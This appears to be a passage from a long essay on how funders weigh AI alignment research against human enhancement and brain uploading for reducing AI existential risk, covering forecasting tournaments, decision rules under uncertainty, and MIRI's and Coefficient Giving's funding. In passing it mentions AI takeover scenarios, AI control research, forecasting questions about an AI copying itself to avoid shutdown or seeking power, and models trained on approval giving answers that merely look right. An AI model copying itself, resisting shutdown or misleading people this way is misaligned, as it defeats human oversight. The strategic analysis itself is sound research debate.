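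Enhancement would not be enough if it sped up alignment and AGI research equally. If AGI would otherwise take 20 years and a solution to alignment 40, doubling both speeds would cut these times to 10 and 20 years. AGI would still come first, and governments would have half as long to react.

One reader of the post argued that intelligence does little for people's sense of what matters, because millions of people have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them are doing anything about AI risk, though they must have heard of it. The reader worried that more intelligence could therefore create harder problems without helping anyone deal with them. tsvibt thought this was a good question, and that the likely answer was that enhancement would still be very valuable, but parenting, other traits and the culture around enhanced children would also matter a great deal.

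On the other side, tsvibt argues that abundance would weaken the motive to build AGI and that more able researchers would see the danger sooner. The second argument fits poorly with what has happened in 2026. The heads of several leading AI companies have called for a slowdown, but their companies are still building more capable systems.

tsvibt also suspected that some very bright children are drawn to AI because they grow up with few equals and learn to prefer ambitious projects they can pursue alone. If there were many more such children, they would have one another, and might rather do science together than build a machine to do it. tsvibt called this quite speculative. Another reply was that if society steers its cleverest people into building AGI, then this is a serious problem in itself, and probably one that takes more brainpower to solve. That reply would excuse enhancement however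 much harm it did, so it can't show that the benefit is larger.

In *New cause area*, a March 2026 appeal for funding, tsvibt guessed that getting strong enhancement in 40 years instead of 50 would cut existential risk by roughly one percentage point, but also wrote "I'm not sure" about whether enhancement helps at all.

### Faster growth and less time

Powerful enhancement would probably make the whole economy grow faster. Muehlhauser gave this effect great weight in 2013. He leaned "sadly" towards the view that slower-growing worlds have a better chance of building Friendly AI, though he had trouble feeling that this was true.

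The view that growth favors AGI over alignment makes sense if much of alignment has to be done in sequence, while many people can work on AGI at once. Suppose that, at present staffing, AGI needs 40 years of work, all of which researchers can divide between them. Alignment needs 30 years, of which 20 are steps that each depend on the one before. Alignment is then finished ten years before AGI. If growth doubles the number of researchers in both fields, AGI takes 20 years, but alignment takes 25, because the extra researchers only halve the ten years of work that can be divided. AGI then arrives five years before alignment is finished.

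tsvibt's case for abundance points the other way. Over several centuries of growing wealth, people have gained longer lives, more liberty and more generous welfare, and tsvibt suspected that the wealth helped to make societies kinder and more far-sighted. Perhaps it did, but the same growth paid for nuclear weapons. One of Muehlhauser's readers had been so persuaded that growth was bad that it strongly affected their vote in 2012, and a year later had "no clue" whether it was good or bad for the far future.

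The growth argument matters less for embryo selection than it did in 2013, because children selected now wouldn't add much to the economy until the late 2040s, and spending on AI is already growing quickly without them.

Persson and Savulescu's warning that cognitive enhancement would speed up dangerous science has held up better. Their argument depended on somebody wanting to kill millions of people, but with AI, well-meaning people could kill that many by mistake.

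### How human feedback made AI safer and easier to sell

Alignment research has already given AI companies one of their most valuable techniques. A language model trained only on text from the internet continues whatever a user types, so it may answer a question with more questions. To correct this, developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model until the second model scores its answers highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, showed in 2017 that this approach could teach a system behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily specify.

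In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained in this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The small model was also more truthful and produced less offensive text. OpenAI used the same method for ChatGPT, which it released at the end of that year. Customers want a model that does what they mean and doesn't insult them, so much of what made the model safer also made it a better product. djbinder's list of the main advances in deep learning includes training from human feedback, which came from alignment researchers, but no recent advance from neuroscientists.

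Critics argue that ChatGPT's success brought money and competitors into AI, leaving less time for alignment. The essayist who opposes emulation research argues more broadly that safety researchers who worked openly on the ideas behind AGI have meaningfully accelerated AI and still don't know how to align it.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, defended it in 2023. He argued that researchers need basic methods that work before they can make much progress on the harder problems those methods leave unsolved. He also argued that holding this one back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made progress more abrupt when somebody finally used it.

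The net effect of training models on human approval depends on how long companies would have taken to find a substitute. They had strong commercial reasons to look for one, and training a model on examples of good answers already achieves some of the same results, so the time lost was probably months or a few years, not decades. The safety gained is real but limited, because a model trained on human approval learns to give answers that look right to people, including some that are wrong.

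Other alignment work has less commercial value. The methods that Chen and colleagues' agents devised for reducing bad behaviour slightly lowered models' scores for following instructions, so a company would adopt them mainly for safety. But agents that can run alignment experiments on their own can also run experiments to make AI more capable.

Even warnings about AI risk can speed up dangerous AI. A reader of *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* pointed out that AI researchers who hear that AGI will be very powerful and very dangerous may believe only the part they already like. A campaign that convinces half of them to be careful and the other half to work harder may achieve nothing.

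### Working only on what unsafe AI can't use

In 2011 Wei Dai suggested that people interested in Friendly AI could avoid the problem by limiting themselves to "single use" topics, meaning those of no help to anyone building unsafe AI. Dai's examples were metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true, and metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress. Research on logical uncertainty, or how confident to be in mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved, could help the builders of any advanced AI. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, could also help them, though to a lesser extent. Dai didn't trust secrecy as an alternative, expecting results to leak soon. By 2012 Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory.

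This rule leaves a funder with little to fund. Dai admitted that the safe topics were not ones "you can throw resources at".

Another participant objected that decision theory is inseparable from the theory of Friendly AI, so if everyone who cared about safety gave it up, they would lose automatically. The participant added that a few people keeping quiet would hardly slow anyone else down. Dai replied that they would only need to stop until enhancement or uploading arrived, or until it became clear that AI would come first. Dai also argued that the group made up a large share of the people trying to get decision theory right for AI, so their silence might matter more than it seemed.

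Dai's rule works only if people can predict what AI developers will find useful, and in two cases they would probably have got it wrong. Dai gave up decision theory, but companies made little use of it when they built today's models from neural networks and enormous amounts of data. Training from human feedback turned out to be useful to developers, but it began as a way to tell machines what people want, and somebody applying the rule in 2017 might well have approved it on those grounds.

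### How certain the direction of each effect is

The direction of the effect is clearest for uploading. The 2011 group, the essayist and djbinder all expected work on uploading to bring AGI closer if it had any effect, disagreeing only about how much. The harm would also come years before any benefit, because partial results would be enough to cause it. Funding uploading is therefore probably harmful on balance unless extra time before AGI is worth very little, or the money goes to something like brain mapping that AI developers can't readily use.

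It is fairly certain that some alignment research has sped up AI, but it also made the same models safer, and people who agree about this history still disagree about the net effect. The balance also differs between projects, so a funder can prefer work that companies would not fund themselves, such as tests for deception, over work that mainly makes a model more pleasant to use.

Human enhancement could speed up AGI if enhanced people join AI companies, or delay it if they persuade others to stop building it. Studies of today's most intelligent people don't show which effect would be larger. A funder who backed embryo selection now would begin to find out only when the first children selected this way chose their careers.

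## Why the choice resists calculation

In principle, a funder could estimate how much each route would lower existential risk per dollar, subtract the harm it might do, and pay for the best one. Muehlhauser started such a calculation in 2012, and djbinder carried one out for uploading in 2026. The arithmetic is simple, but nobody knows most of the inputs, and people who have thought about them for years still disagree widely.

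### Where the uncertainty comes from

Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, noted that forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened. Insurers, for example, can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down. AI has no such record, because humanity will build its first superintelligence at most once and nobody can count how many civilisations have survived the arrival of advanced AI.

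Good analysis can sometimes make up for missing experience. In *Strategic research on AI risk*, Muehlhauser cited Norman Rasmussen's study of nuclear power stations, which correctly predicted several details of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. But Rasmussen could use data on how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody has similar data for the parts of a superintelligence, or even knows what those parts will be.

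The difficulty of alignment is also partly a fact of mathematics and philosophy, like a distant digit of pi that no one has calculated. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical truth, so it gives no guidance to someone who can't work out the answer. One in ten is a sensible probability for any given value of the digit, but no probability is as obvious for Wei Dai's example, that a safe superintelligence would take at least ten people with an IQ of 200 to build, which would rule out building one from scratch first. Dai thought it was hard to do much better than gut instinct without good formal tools for this kind of uncertainty. People could train their instincts by studying the history of AI and philosophy, but Dai did not expect this to be enough to reconcile people whose instincts were very different.

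The routes also affect one another, so a funder can't value them separately. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* includes among its open questions how much neuroscience helps AI developers rather than emulation, and which problems people must solve themselves before leaving the rest to an AI. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of a long moratorium and a 30 per cent chance that enhanced researchers would solve alignment during one. This route then has a 3 per cent chance of success. Doubling either figure alone adds 3 percentage points, but doubling both adds 9. The value of a grant for enhancement therefore depends on what others are doing about a moratorium.

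Interactions between factors can change which outcome people should hope for. For example, Convergence Analysis pointed out that AGI in five years might be better than AGI in 20 if alignment turned out to be easy, although most people who worry about AI would prefer the later date.

Finally, a small change in assumptions can turn a benefit into a harm. For example, the value of an extra year before AGI determines whether djbinder's $100 million for uploading does good or harm. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) describes a similar problem in AI control, research on preventing an AI from doing damage even if its goals are bad. This work might reduce the chance of an AI takeover, but might also make companies complacent or draw people away from something more useful. DiGiovanni guessed that a project could change the chance of a takeover by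 between −2 and +1 percentage points, and the chance of a future run by benevolent humans by between −0.5 and +1.

DiGiovanni said that these numbers were deliberately arbitrary, because no evidence would justify narrower ranges. Both ranges lean towards a benefit, so someone who used the midpoints would fund the project, but they would have no good reason to choose the midpoints.

### Muehlhauser's probability tree

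The tree Muehlhauser published in April 2012 begins with the question of which transformative event will come first. He gave each answer a probability only to show how the method works.

| What comes first | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| Friendly AI | 1% |
| Unfriendly AI | 52% |
| Whole-brain emulation | 7% |
| Another catastrophe | 35% |
| Something else | 5% |

Muehlhauser then showed how to add a decision to the tree. In one version, a private group that cares about safety invests at least $30 billion in emulation within 30 years. The group might then have a small chance of reaching emulation before any government, uploading researchers, and having them work out Friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one. A funder could see what the investment would achieve by comparing the probabilities with and without it. Muehlhauser imagined a tree with hundreds or thousands of branching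 points, and software that would vary each input to find which mattered most.

He did not build it. The project was too large for him at the time, and he worried that putting so many "made-up probabilities" into a tree might not help much. One reader pointed out that even the small example was inconsistent, because the probabilities should add up to 100 per cent both with the investment and without it. Another objected that the categories didn't match the kinds of work people do. For instance, an ordinary AI project might stumble on a way to make its system friendly, and a Friendly AI project might produce an unfriendly one. This reader saw no way to estimate the total probability of a category with so many different possibilities.

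Larger models quickly produce too many scenarios to analyze. Convergence Analysis described a model by Kilian and colleagues that has 14 factors, such as how fast AI develops and who leads. The possible values of these factors combine into more than 15 million scenarios. The researchers reduced these to four by asking experts which values were likely, so the result depends on the experts' forecasts.

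Small errors in the steps of a probability estimate can combine into a large error in the result. *AI Probability Trees* summarises a six-step estimate by Joe Carlsmith, who no longer fully endorses the numbers. The estimate gives a 65 per cent chance that advanced AI becomes possible by 2070, 80 per cent that people have incentives to build it, and 40 per cent that making it aligned is much harder than making it look aligned. It then gives 65 per cent that misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage, 40 per cent that they permanently disempower humanity, and 95 per cent that this is an existential catastrophe. Multiplying these gives about 5 per cent. If every step were 10 percentage points less likely, the result would be 1.6 per cent. If every step were 10 points more likely, with the last one capped at 100 per cent, it would be about 13 per cent. Few people could defend 65 per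 cent over 75 per cent for any of these steps, yet shifts of 10 points in either direction produce results that differ about eightfold.

### A number nobody knows

Muehlhauser's tree shows which technology comes first, but not whether the outcome is good. Even if we assume, for simplicity, that Friendly AI always ends well and unfriendly AI never does, emulation could end well or badly.

In an invented example, a funder has enough money for only one of two programmes. Spending it on alignment would move 1 percentage point of probability from unfriendly AI to Friendly AI. Spending it on emulation would move 5 points from unfriendly AI to emulation. If *p* is the chance that a world that reaches emulation first ends well, emulation raises the chance of a good outcome by 5*p* points, compared with 1 point for alignment. The two programmes do equal good when *p* is 20 per cent. Alignment does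 twice as much good as emulation when *p* is 10 per cent, and half as much when *p* is 40 per cent.

Nobody knows whether *p* is above or below 20 per cent. It depends on whether an upload would keep the original person's values, whether its makers could stop it from copying itself without limit, and whether uploads would solve alignment before someone else built a superintelligence. No one has made an upload, so there is no evidence on these questions that could show whether *p* is closer to 10 per cent or 40.

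The break-even point also moves easily, and the 1 and 5 points used to calculate it are guesses too. If spending on emulation sped up unfriendly AI enough to halve the 1 per cent chance that Friendly AI comes first, emulation's benefit would fall to 5*p* minus 0.5 points, and *p* would have to be 30 per cent for emulation to match alignment.

### Forecasters who could not agree

Asking many well-informed people and letting them argue can improve on individual guesses. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100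 from any cause at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent.

The participants debated for four months and could earn money by persuading others, but neither side changed the other's views much. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) noted that this would be puzzling if people were carefully weighing the evidence. It is less puzzling if they look for evidence that supports what they already believe, especially on questions so distant that they will never face embarrassment for being wrong. Some participants instead blamed the format, which required them to argue in written comments and often wait days for a reply. About half of the experts dropped out.

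Estimates of extinction risk can depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. Members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less easily swayed, but nobody had tested the effect on them at the time.

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. This is some evidence in the experts' favour. But across all 38 questions, the more accurate participants were neither more nor less worried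 about existential risk than the rest, so accuracy on these questions doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but at the end the median worried participant still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 per cent. The institute traced part of the gap to different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived.

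The participants also looked for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to reduce their disagreement by only about 5 per cent.

Agreeing on the size of the risk would not settle which route to choose. Two people who both put it at 20 per cent can disagree about whether alignment research or enhancement would reduce it more.

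### Which questions would tell people most

The institute's researchers also tried to find better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions and narrowed these down in a quick round. Eight superforecasters and 11 experts then rated the most promising ones.

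The researchers ranked the questions by value of information. A question scores highly if the event it concerns would change someone's forecast a great deal and they think it could well happen. The maximum score, 100 per cent, is the value of learning for certain whether AI would cause extinction. For example, someone might put that risk at 25 per cent and see a one in five chance of some reassuring event. If the event would lower their estimate to 6 per cent and its absence would raise it to 30 per cent, the question scores about 5 per cent.

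| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Is there still no AGI that appears well aligned by 2070? | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| By 2070, is AI investment high, alignment apparently very hard, and political attention too low? | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2050, has AI killed over a million people by accident, without an effective response? | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, is AI stopping many people from voting, travelling or using their money? | 3.6% | 1.3% |
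| By 2050, have developers had to shut down an expensive AI that was seeking power? | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| A popular forecasting question about brain emulation | 0.2% | Not asked |

Experts learned most from questions about alignment, and superforecasters from questions about actual harm. But only four to six experts answered each question, and a single person could change the ranking. The question about AI stopping people from voting or using their money scored high mostly because one superforecaster would raise their estimate a hundredfold if that happened. None of the differences between the superforecasters' scores was statistically significant.

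People also disagreed about what some events would mean. The experts thought extinction would be 1.9 times as likely if AI had already stopped many people from voting, travelling or using their money. But worried participants in the 2023 project said that a series of worsening AI disasters would make them less pessimistic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they expected the disasters to make governments and the public take the danger seriously.

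The ranking is only partly useful to a funder because it measures how much an answer would change someone's estimate of the risk, and a funder needs answers that would change where the money goes. News that alignment is harder than expected might raise everyone's estimate but leave them divided over whether to spend more on alignment research or switch to enhancement.

### Acting on a best guess

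The standard advice for someone who doesn't know a probability is to estimate it anyway, by whatever means, and choose the option with the highest expected value. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves presents this as a sceptic's reply to people who feel lost in such cases. On this view, someone who thinks *p* is 25 per cent should fund emulation in the invented example and has no rational reason to remain uneasy.

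This approach always gives an answer, which is useful because a funder has to do something with the money. One argument also holds that people who refuse to rank their options can lose out. Suppose a funder can't say whether an alignment project or an uploading project is better, and is willing to swap either for the other. The funder swaps an alignment project that comes with a free safety audit for the uploading project, then swaps that for the same alignment project without the audit. Each swap seemed acceptable, but the funder has lost the audit and gained nothing. DiGiovanni (2026), in another article called *Cluelessness*, replied that this argument relies on a doubtful principle, roughly that people should ignore their earlier choices when making a new one. A funder who remembers giving up the audit can refuse the last swap.

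The main objection to best guesses is that they are arbitrary. Two funders with the same evidence could guess probabilities of 10 per cent and 40 per cent, back opposite programmes, and have no way to show each other wrong. A defender can answer that guesses only need to be slightly better than chance to be worth following. Judgements about next year's AI models probably meet that standard, because people can check them and learn from the results, but nobody has checked any judgement about how a world of uploads would turn out.

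### Cluelessness

Greaves explored the alternative that people sometimes shouldn't have a single probability. She distinguished two ways the effects of an action can be unknown. In one, the possible effects are symmetrical. For example, helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, which changes who meets whom and which children are born, and one of those children might become a dictator. But not helping her is just as likely to have that effect, so the possibility makes no difference to the expected value of helping.

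Greaves used the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Her example was giving people bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. This effect could be larger than the direct benefit of the nets. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between simple and complex cluelessness fails and that the problem is worse than she believed.

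The choice between routes looks like a case of complex cluelessness. Enhanced people might solve alignment or join AI companies, and uploading research might produce trustworthy minds or better AI. There are specific reasons to think each of these could happen, and nothing guarantees that the good and bad effects cancel out.

Greaves suggested representing this state of mind as a set of probabilities instead of one. In the invented example, a funder might consider every value of *p* from 10 to 40 per cent reasonable. Emulation is then worth between 0.5 and 2 points, compared with 1 for alignment. Greaves then compared rules for what such a person may choose. A liberal rule permits an option unless another is better on every probability in the set, so the funder may choose either programme. A restrictive rule forbids an option if another is better on any probability in the set, so it forbids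 both programmes. Under a third rule, it is indeterminate whether the funder may choose either one.

If two programmes were exactly tied, a small improvement to one would be enough to choose it. But if the emulation money moved 5.1 points instead of 5, emulation would be worth between 0.51 and 2.04 points, and the funder would be no closer to a decision.

The best reply is that the range of probabilities may be too wide. Greaves and William MacAskill have argued that no reasonable set of probabilities is wide enough to undermine the case for reducing AI risk. For example, they didn't think any reasonable estimate would be as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100. Their reply is more convincing about whether to work on AI risk than about how. Someone can be confident that work on AI risk does good and still have no idea whether alignment or enhancement deserves the next grant. Greaves also allowed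 that the sceptic might be right.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni argued that calculation is even harder because people are unaware of many possible outcomes. Some have never occurred to anyone. Others have been described too vaguely to evaluate. For example, "a misaligned AI takes over" could mean that the AI kills everyone or that it leaves people a small share of the universe's resources.

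DiGiovanni argued from three premises that caring equally about everyone, now and in the future, can't by itself justify preferring any action to another. The first is that preferring an action on these grounds requires some reason to expect its total consequences to be better. The second is that people have no such reason if their understanding of those consequences is too vague, and the third is that everyone's understanding is that vague. The argument doesn't recommend inaction, because doing nothing is also an action, and people may still have other reasons to act, such as compassion or honesty.

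The history of this debate gives the argument some support. Muehlhauser's tree had no branch, apart from "something else", for AI systems that can do useful alignment research but are neither reliably friendly nor able to take over. Such systems have since become central to the case for alignment research.

One reply is that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out, since nobody has reason to expect more of one than the other. DiGiovanni answered that the balance can't be exact, because discovering a new danger should change a person's view of what else they have missed. People also tend to notice ideas that interest them or favour action, and nobody knows which way this biases the list of effects they have thought of.

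The researcher Richard Ngo made the stronger objection that people also face unknown consequences in ordinary life, yet no one thinks they are clueless about everything. DiGiovanni responded that understanding is too vague when the result of a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. A later critic pointed out that it is unclear at what point understanding becomes too vague. It also matters how much of the future a person is trying to improve. Someone whose main aim is to stop AI from killing people alive today can ignore most of the effects that trouble DiGiovanni, such as how a future civilisation would treat distant galaxies.

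### Choosing without a single probability

Another response is to choose a strategy that should do reasonably well whatever turns out to be true. Convergence Analysis recommended scenario planning, in which people judge each strategy against several possible futures instead of one forecast. Anthropic, for example, has considered futures in which alignment is easy, moderately hard or extremely hard. It argued that developing safety methods and ways to measure safety would be useful in all three, even the hardest, where the failure of those methods would help convince others that the danger was real.

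Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive makes the comparison harder. If AGI is five years away and nobody delays it, enhancement and uploading achieve almost nothing, while alignment research may help unless alignment is extremely hard. If AGI is 50 years away and alignment is extremely hard, enhancement may be the best choice. Alignment research does some good in more of these futures than the other two options, but no option is best in all of them.

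Under DiGiovanni's own, stricter rule, one strategy counts as better than another only if it is better on every reasonable estimate. This avoids arbitrary judgements but leaves almost every real choice undecided.

Other rules do give an answer. A cautious funder could choose the option with the best worst case, or minimise regret, which is how far a choice falls short of what would have been best in hindsight. The table applies both rules to the invented example, assuming that half the money does half as much good as all of it.

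| How the funder divides the money | Benefit if *p* is 10% | Benefit if *p* is 40% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to alignment | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| All to emulation | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Half to each | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Two-thirds to emulation | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.33 |

The cautious funder should give everything to alignment, which is worth 1 point whatever happens, while the funder who wants to minimise regret should give two-thirds to emulation. Both answers depend on the range chosen for *p*. If the range were 5 to 25 per cent, minimising regret would mean giving only a quarter to emulation. People may find it easier to agree on a range than on a single number, but they still have to choose its endpoints.

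### One route or several

Uncertainty alone is no reason for a funder who maximises expected value to divide their money between routes. Investors spread their savings because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. But cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth the same whether it is the first point or the tenth. If each dollar spent on a route does as much good as the one before, the funder should give everything to the route with the highest expected value, even if its lead is small and very uncertain.

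Research funding has diminishing returns because the first researchers in a field take the most promising projects and leave weaker ones for those who follow. A funder should therefore move money between routes until the last dollar does equal good in each. Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit of spending grows with its square root, and that alignment does twice as much good as uploading for the same amount. With *x* million dollars for alignment and *y* million for uploading, the total benefit is 2√*x* + √*y*, and the last dollar does equal good in both when *x* is four times *y*. A funder with $100 million should then give $80 million to alignment and $20 million to uploading, even though uploading is clearly the weaker route. This split produces 22.4 units of benefit, compared with 20 if alignment gets everything.

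djbinder's estimates for uploading fall even faster. The first $10 million would reduce existential risk by 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, but the next $90 million would achieve only about 0.17. A funder could reasonably pay for the first part and refuse the rest, provided that the small grant didn't also speed up dangerous AI.

Returns diminish with the total that everyone spends, so how a funder should divide its money depends on its size. A foundation that supplies most of a field's money will see its returns fall as it spends, and should usually support several routes. Someone with $10,000 is too small a funder to affect the returns and should give it all to the route where the next dollar does the most good. That may well be a route that large funders have neglected, even if it would be a poor use of a large funder's whole budget.

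Some projects have increasing returns instead, at least up to a point. An alliance that pays for only half of the $30 billion emulation programme may get nothing that reduces the risk, because half a brain scan does not produce a partly working upload. Small contributions to such a project are worthwhile only if there is a good chance that others will pay for the rest.

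## What funders and research groups have chosen

Funders have had no reliable way to calculate how to divide their money. Most of what they give to reduce AI risk pays for work on AI itself, and very little goes to human enhancement or uploading. MIRI, which did much to start the debate, has largely given up alignment research. It now spends its money campaigning for a halt to AI development, with little going to enhancement or uploading.

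### MIRI's changes of course

Yudkowsky and two others founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003, according to the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024). From about 2006 to 2012, it mainly tried to build communities of people interested in existential risk. Its *Strategic Plan* (2011) put attendance at its annual conference at about 1,000. Muehlhauser's series on strategy dates from the end of this period.

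In 2013 the institute took its present name, cut back its public outreach and moved its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. "Valuable strategic research on AI risk reduction is difficult to purchase," MIRI (2013) explained. Few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had written up most of the existing analysis clearly. Mathematics was easier to share, since a mathematician can work on a well-stated problem without caring about AI risk. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on one of MIRI's draft results within hours of it appearing online. Mathematical research was also cheap, with a small workshop costing about $5,000.

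These reasons mostly concern what a small organisation could buy with its money, and they don't show that mathematics would lower the risk more than enhancement or uploading would. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant gives two more reasons: nobody else was going to make technical progress, and some strategic insights would come only from doing the technical work.

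Wei Dai was not persuaded, and in an online exchange with Muehlhauser that year he complained that MIRI was drawing talented people into problems closely connected with AGI. He asked how MIRI would get them all to stop if it later decided that the work was dangerous. Muehlhauser conceded that the workshops had produced very little strategic information so far. He also thought a non-profit had only a slim chance of building Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, but he hoped the work would at least show how hard the problem was.

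MIRI started a second, more engineering-heavy research programme in 2017. By the end of 2020, Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

MIRI settled on a political plan. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the organisation as "increasingly pessimistic that humanity will be able to solve the alignment problem in time". MIRI was relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to stop frontier AI for a very long time. OpenAI's latest models and the public's reaction to warnings about extinction had both impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. In its communications strategy that May, MIRI (2024) gave its objective as "to convince major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". It called its policy work "very unlikely to save us", but thought every other plan it knew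 of was even less likely to work.

According to a footnote to the 2024 update, Soares thought regulators would have trouble telling when it was safe to resume work on AI. He therefore proposed that researchers stop trying to build AGI from scratch and pursue uploading or enhancement instead, where the risks are lower and success is easier to recognise. This view of uploading is much more favourable than Muehlhauser's in 2012, when he thought that accelerating it would probably increase the risk. The difference makes sense if a halt is already in force, because AI companies would then have less opportunity to exploit partial results. Soares and Yudkowsky also think people should not attempt alignment at all at their present level of ability, according to another footnote.

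Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the change, arguing in the same document that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. One reader objected that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem is too hard for ordinary humans. This is a good reply to the claim about ability but a weaker one to the claim about time, since most of the MIRI researchers who answered a poll in late 2023 expected AGI within ten years.

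For 2026, MIRI (2025) planned to spend about $8 million, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, mostly on AI governance. It kept a small amount of alignment research and listed no spending on enhancement. On their web page *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky and Soares support enhancement in a less expensive way, by inviting investors, biologists and policymakers to get in touch and offering to introduce them to one another. Someone who thinks enhancement is useless without a halt to AI development has good reason to fund work toward a halt first.

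Donors were slow to support the new strategy but later gave generously. MIRI's first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reported a further $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

### The largest funder

Moskovitz is also a main funder of Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. It advises Good Ventures, the foundation he started with Cari Tuna, and other donors on which grants to make. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The organization expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and in August alone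 it committed slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which works on AI control, will get more than $70 million over two years. Another $10 million, approved 12 days after the first conversation, will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. MIRI had much the same idea in 2013, but its workshops cost only about $5,000 each.

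The main reason for the increase is that many experts, including the head of this programme, now think AI could transform the world within a few years. Coefficient Giving isn't relying entirely on that forecast. One team plans for transformative AI arriving very soon, while the others work on particular themes and plan for a range of dates.

Open Philanthropy has long hedged its giving. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, called its approach "worldview diversification". A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs, about ethics or about what counts as good evidence, that favours one kind of giving over others. For example, someone who cares equally about animals and people will want to help farm animals, while someone who gives great weight to future generations will want to prevent extinction. Karnofsky proposed giving substantial sums to each worldview that seemed plausible, even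 if one looked best. His reasons included diminishing returns and the chance that the favoured worldview was wrong.

The organisation still divides its money between causes this way, and in 2026 it was increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare as well as for AI. It has described no similar arrangement for the disagreement within AI risk. Somebody who believes that today's researchers can't solve alignment holds a different worldview from Irving's, in roughly Karnofsky's sense, and could ask for a budget on the same grounds. None of the grants highlighted in Coefficient Giving's 2026 account is for enhancement or uploading, though it makes hundreds of grants and may have made smaller ones in these areas.

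In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges the drawbacks of having one dominant funder. Good Ventures turns down some opportunities that Coefficient Giving considers outstanding. Campaigners also need donors who suit their politics and country. A conservative group, for instance, does better with money from conservative donors. Coefficient Giving also admits that it was slow to see how much more valuable AI progress was making technical safety research, and says it was glad that a smaller fund had moved first.

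The article also argues that the whole field is small. Philanthropists gave between $9 billion and $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety the following year. For these reasons, Coefficient Giving said it could usually find outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. The article's examples are all work on AI or AI policy, so this estimate isn't clearly a reason to fund the neglected routes.

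Other large donors are now joining in. The estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking or giving grants, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total and just over half of the 2026 total. These totals cover much more than alignment research, including policy, cybersecurity and forecasting.

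### Money for enhancement and uploading

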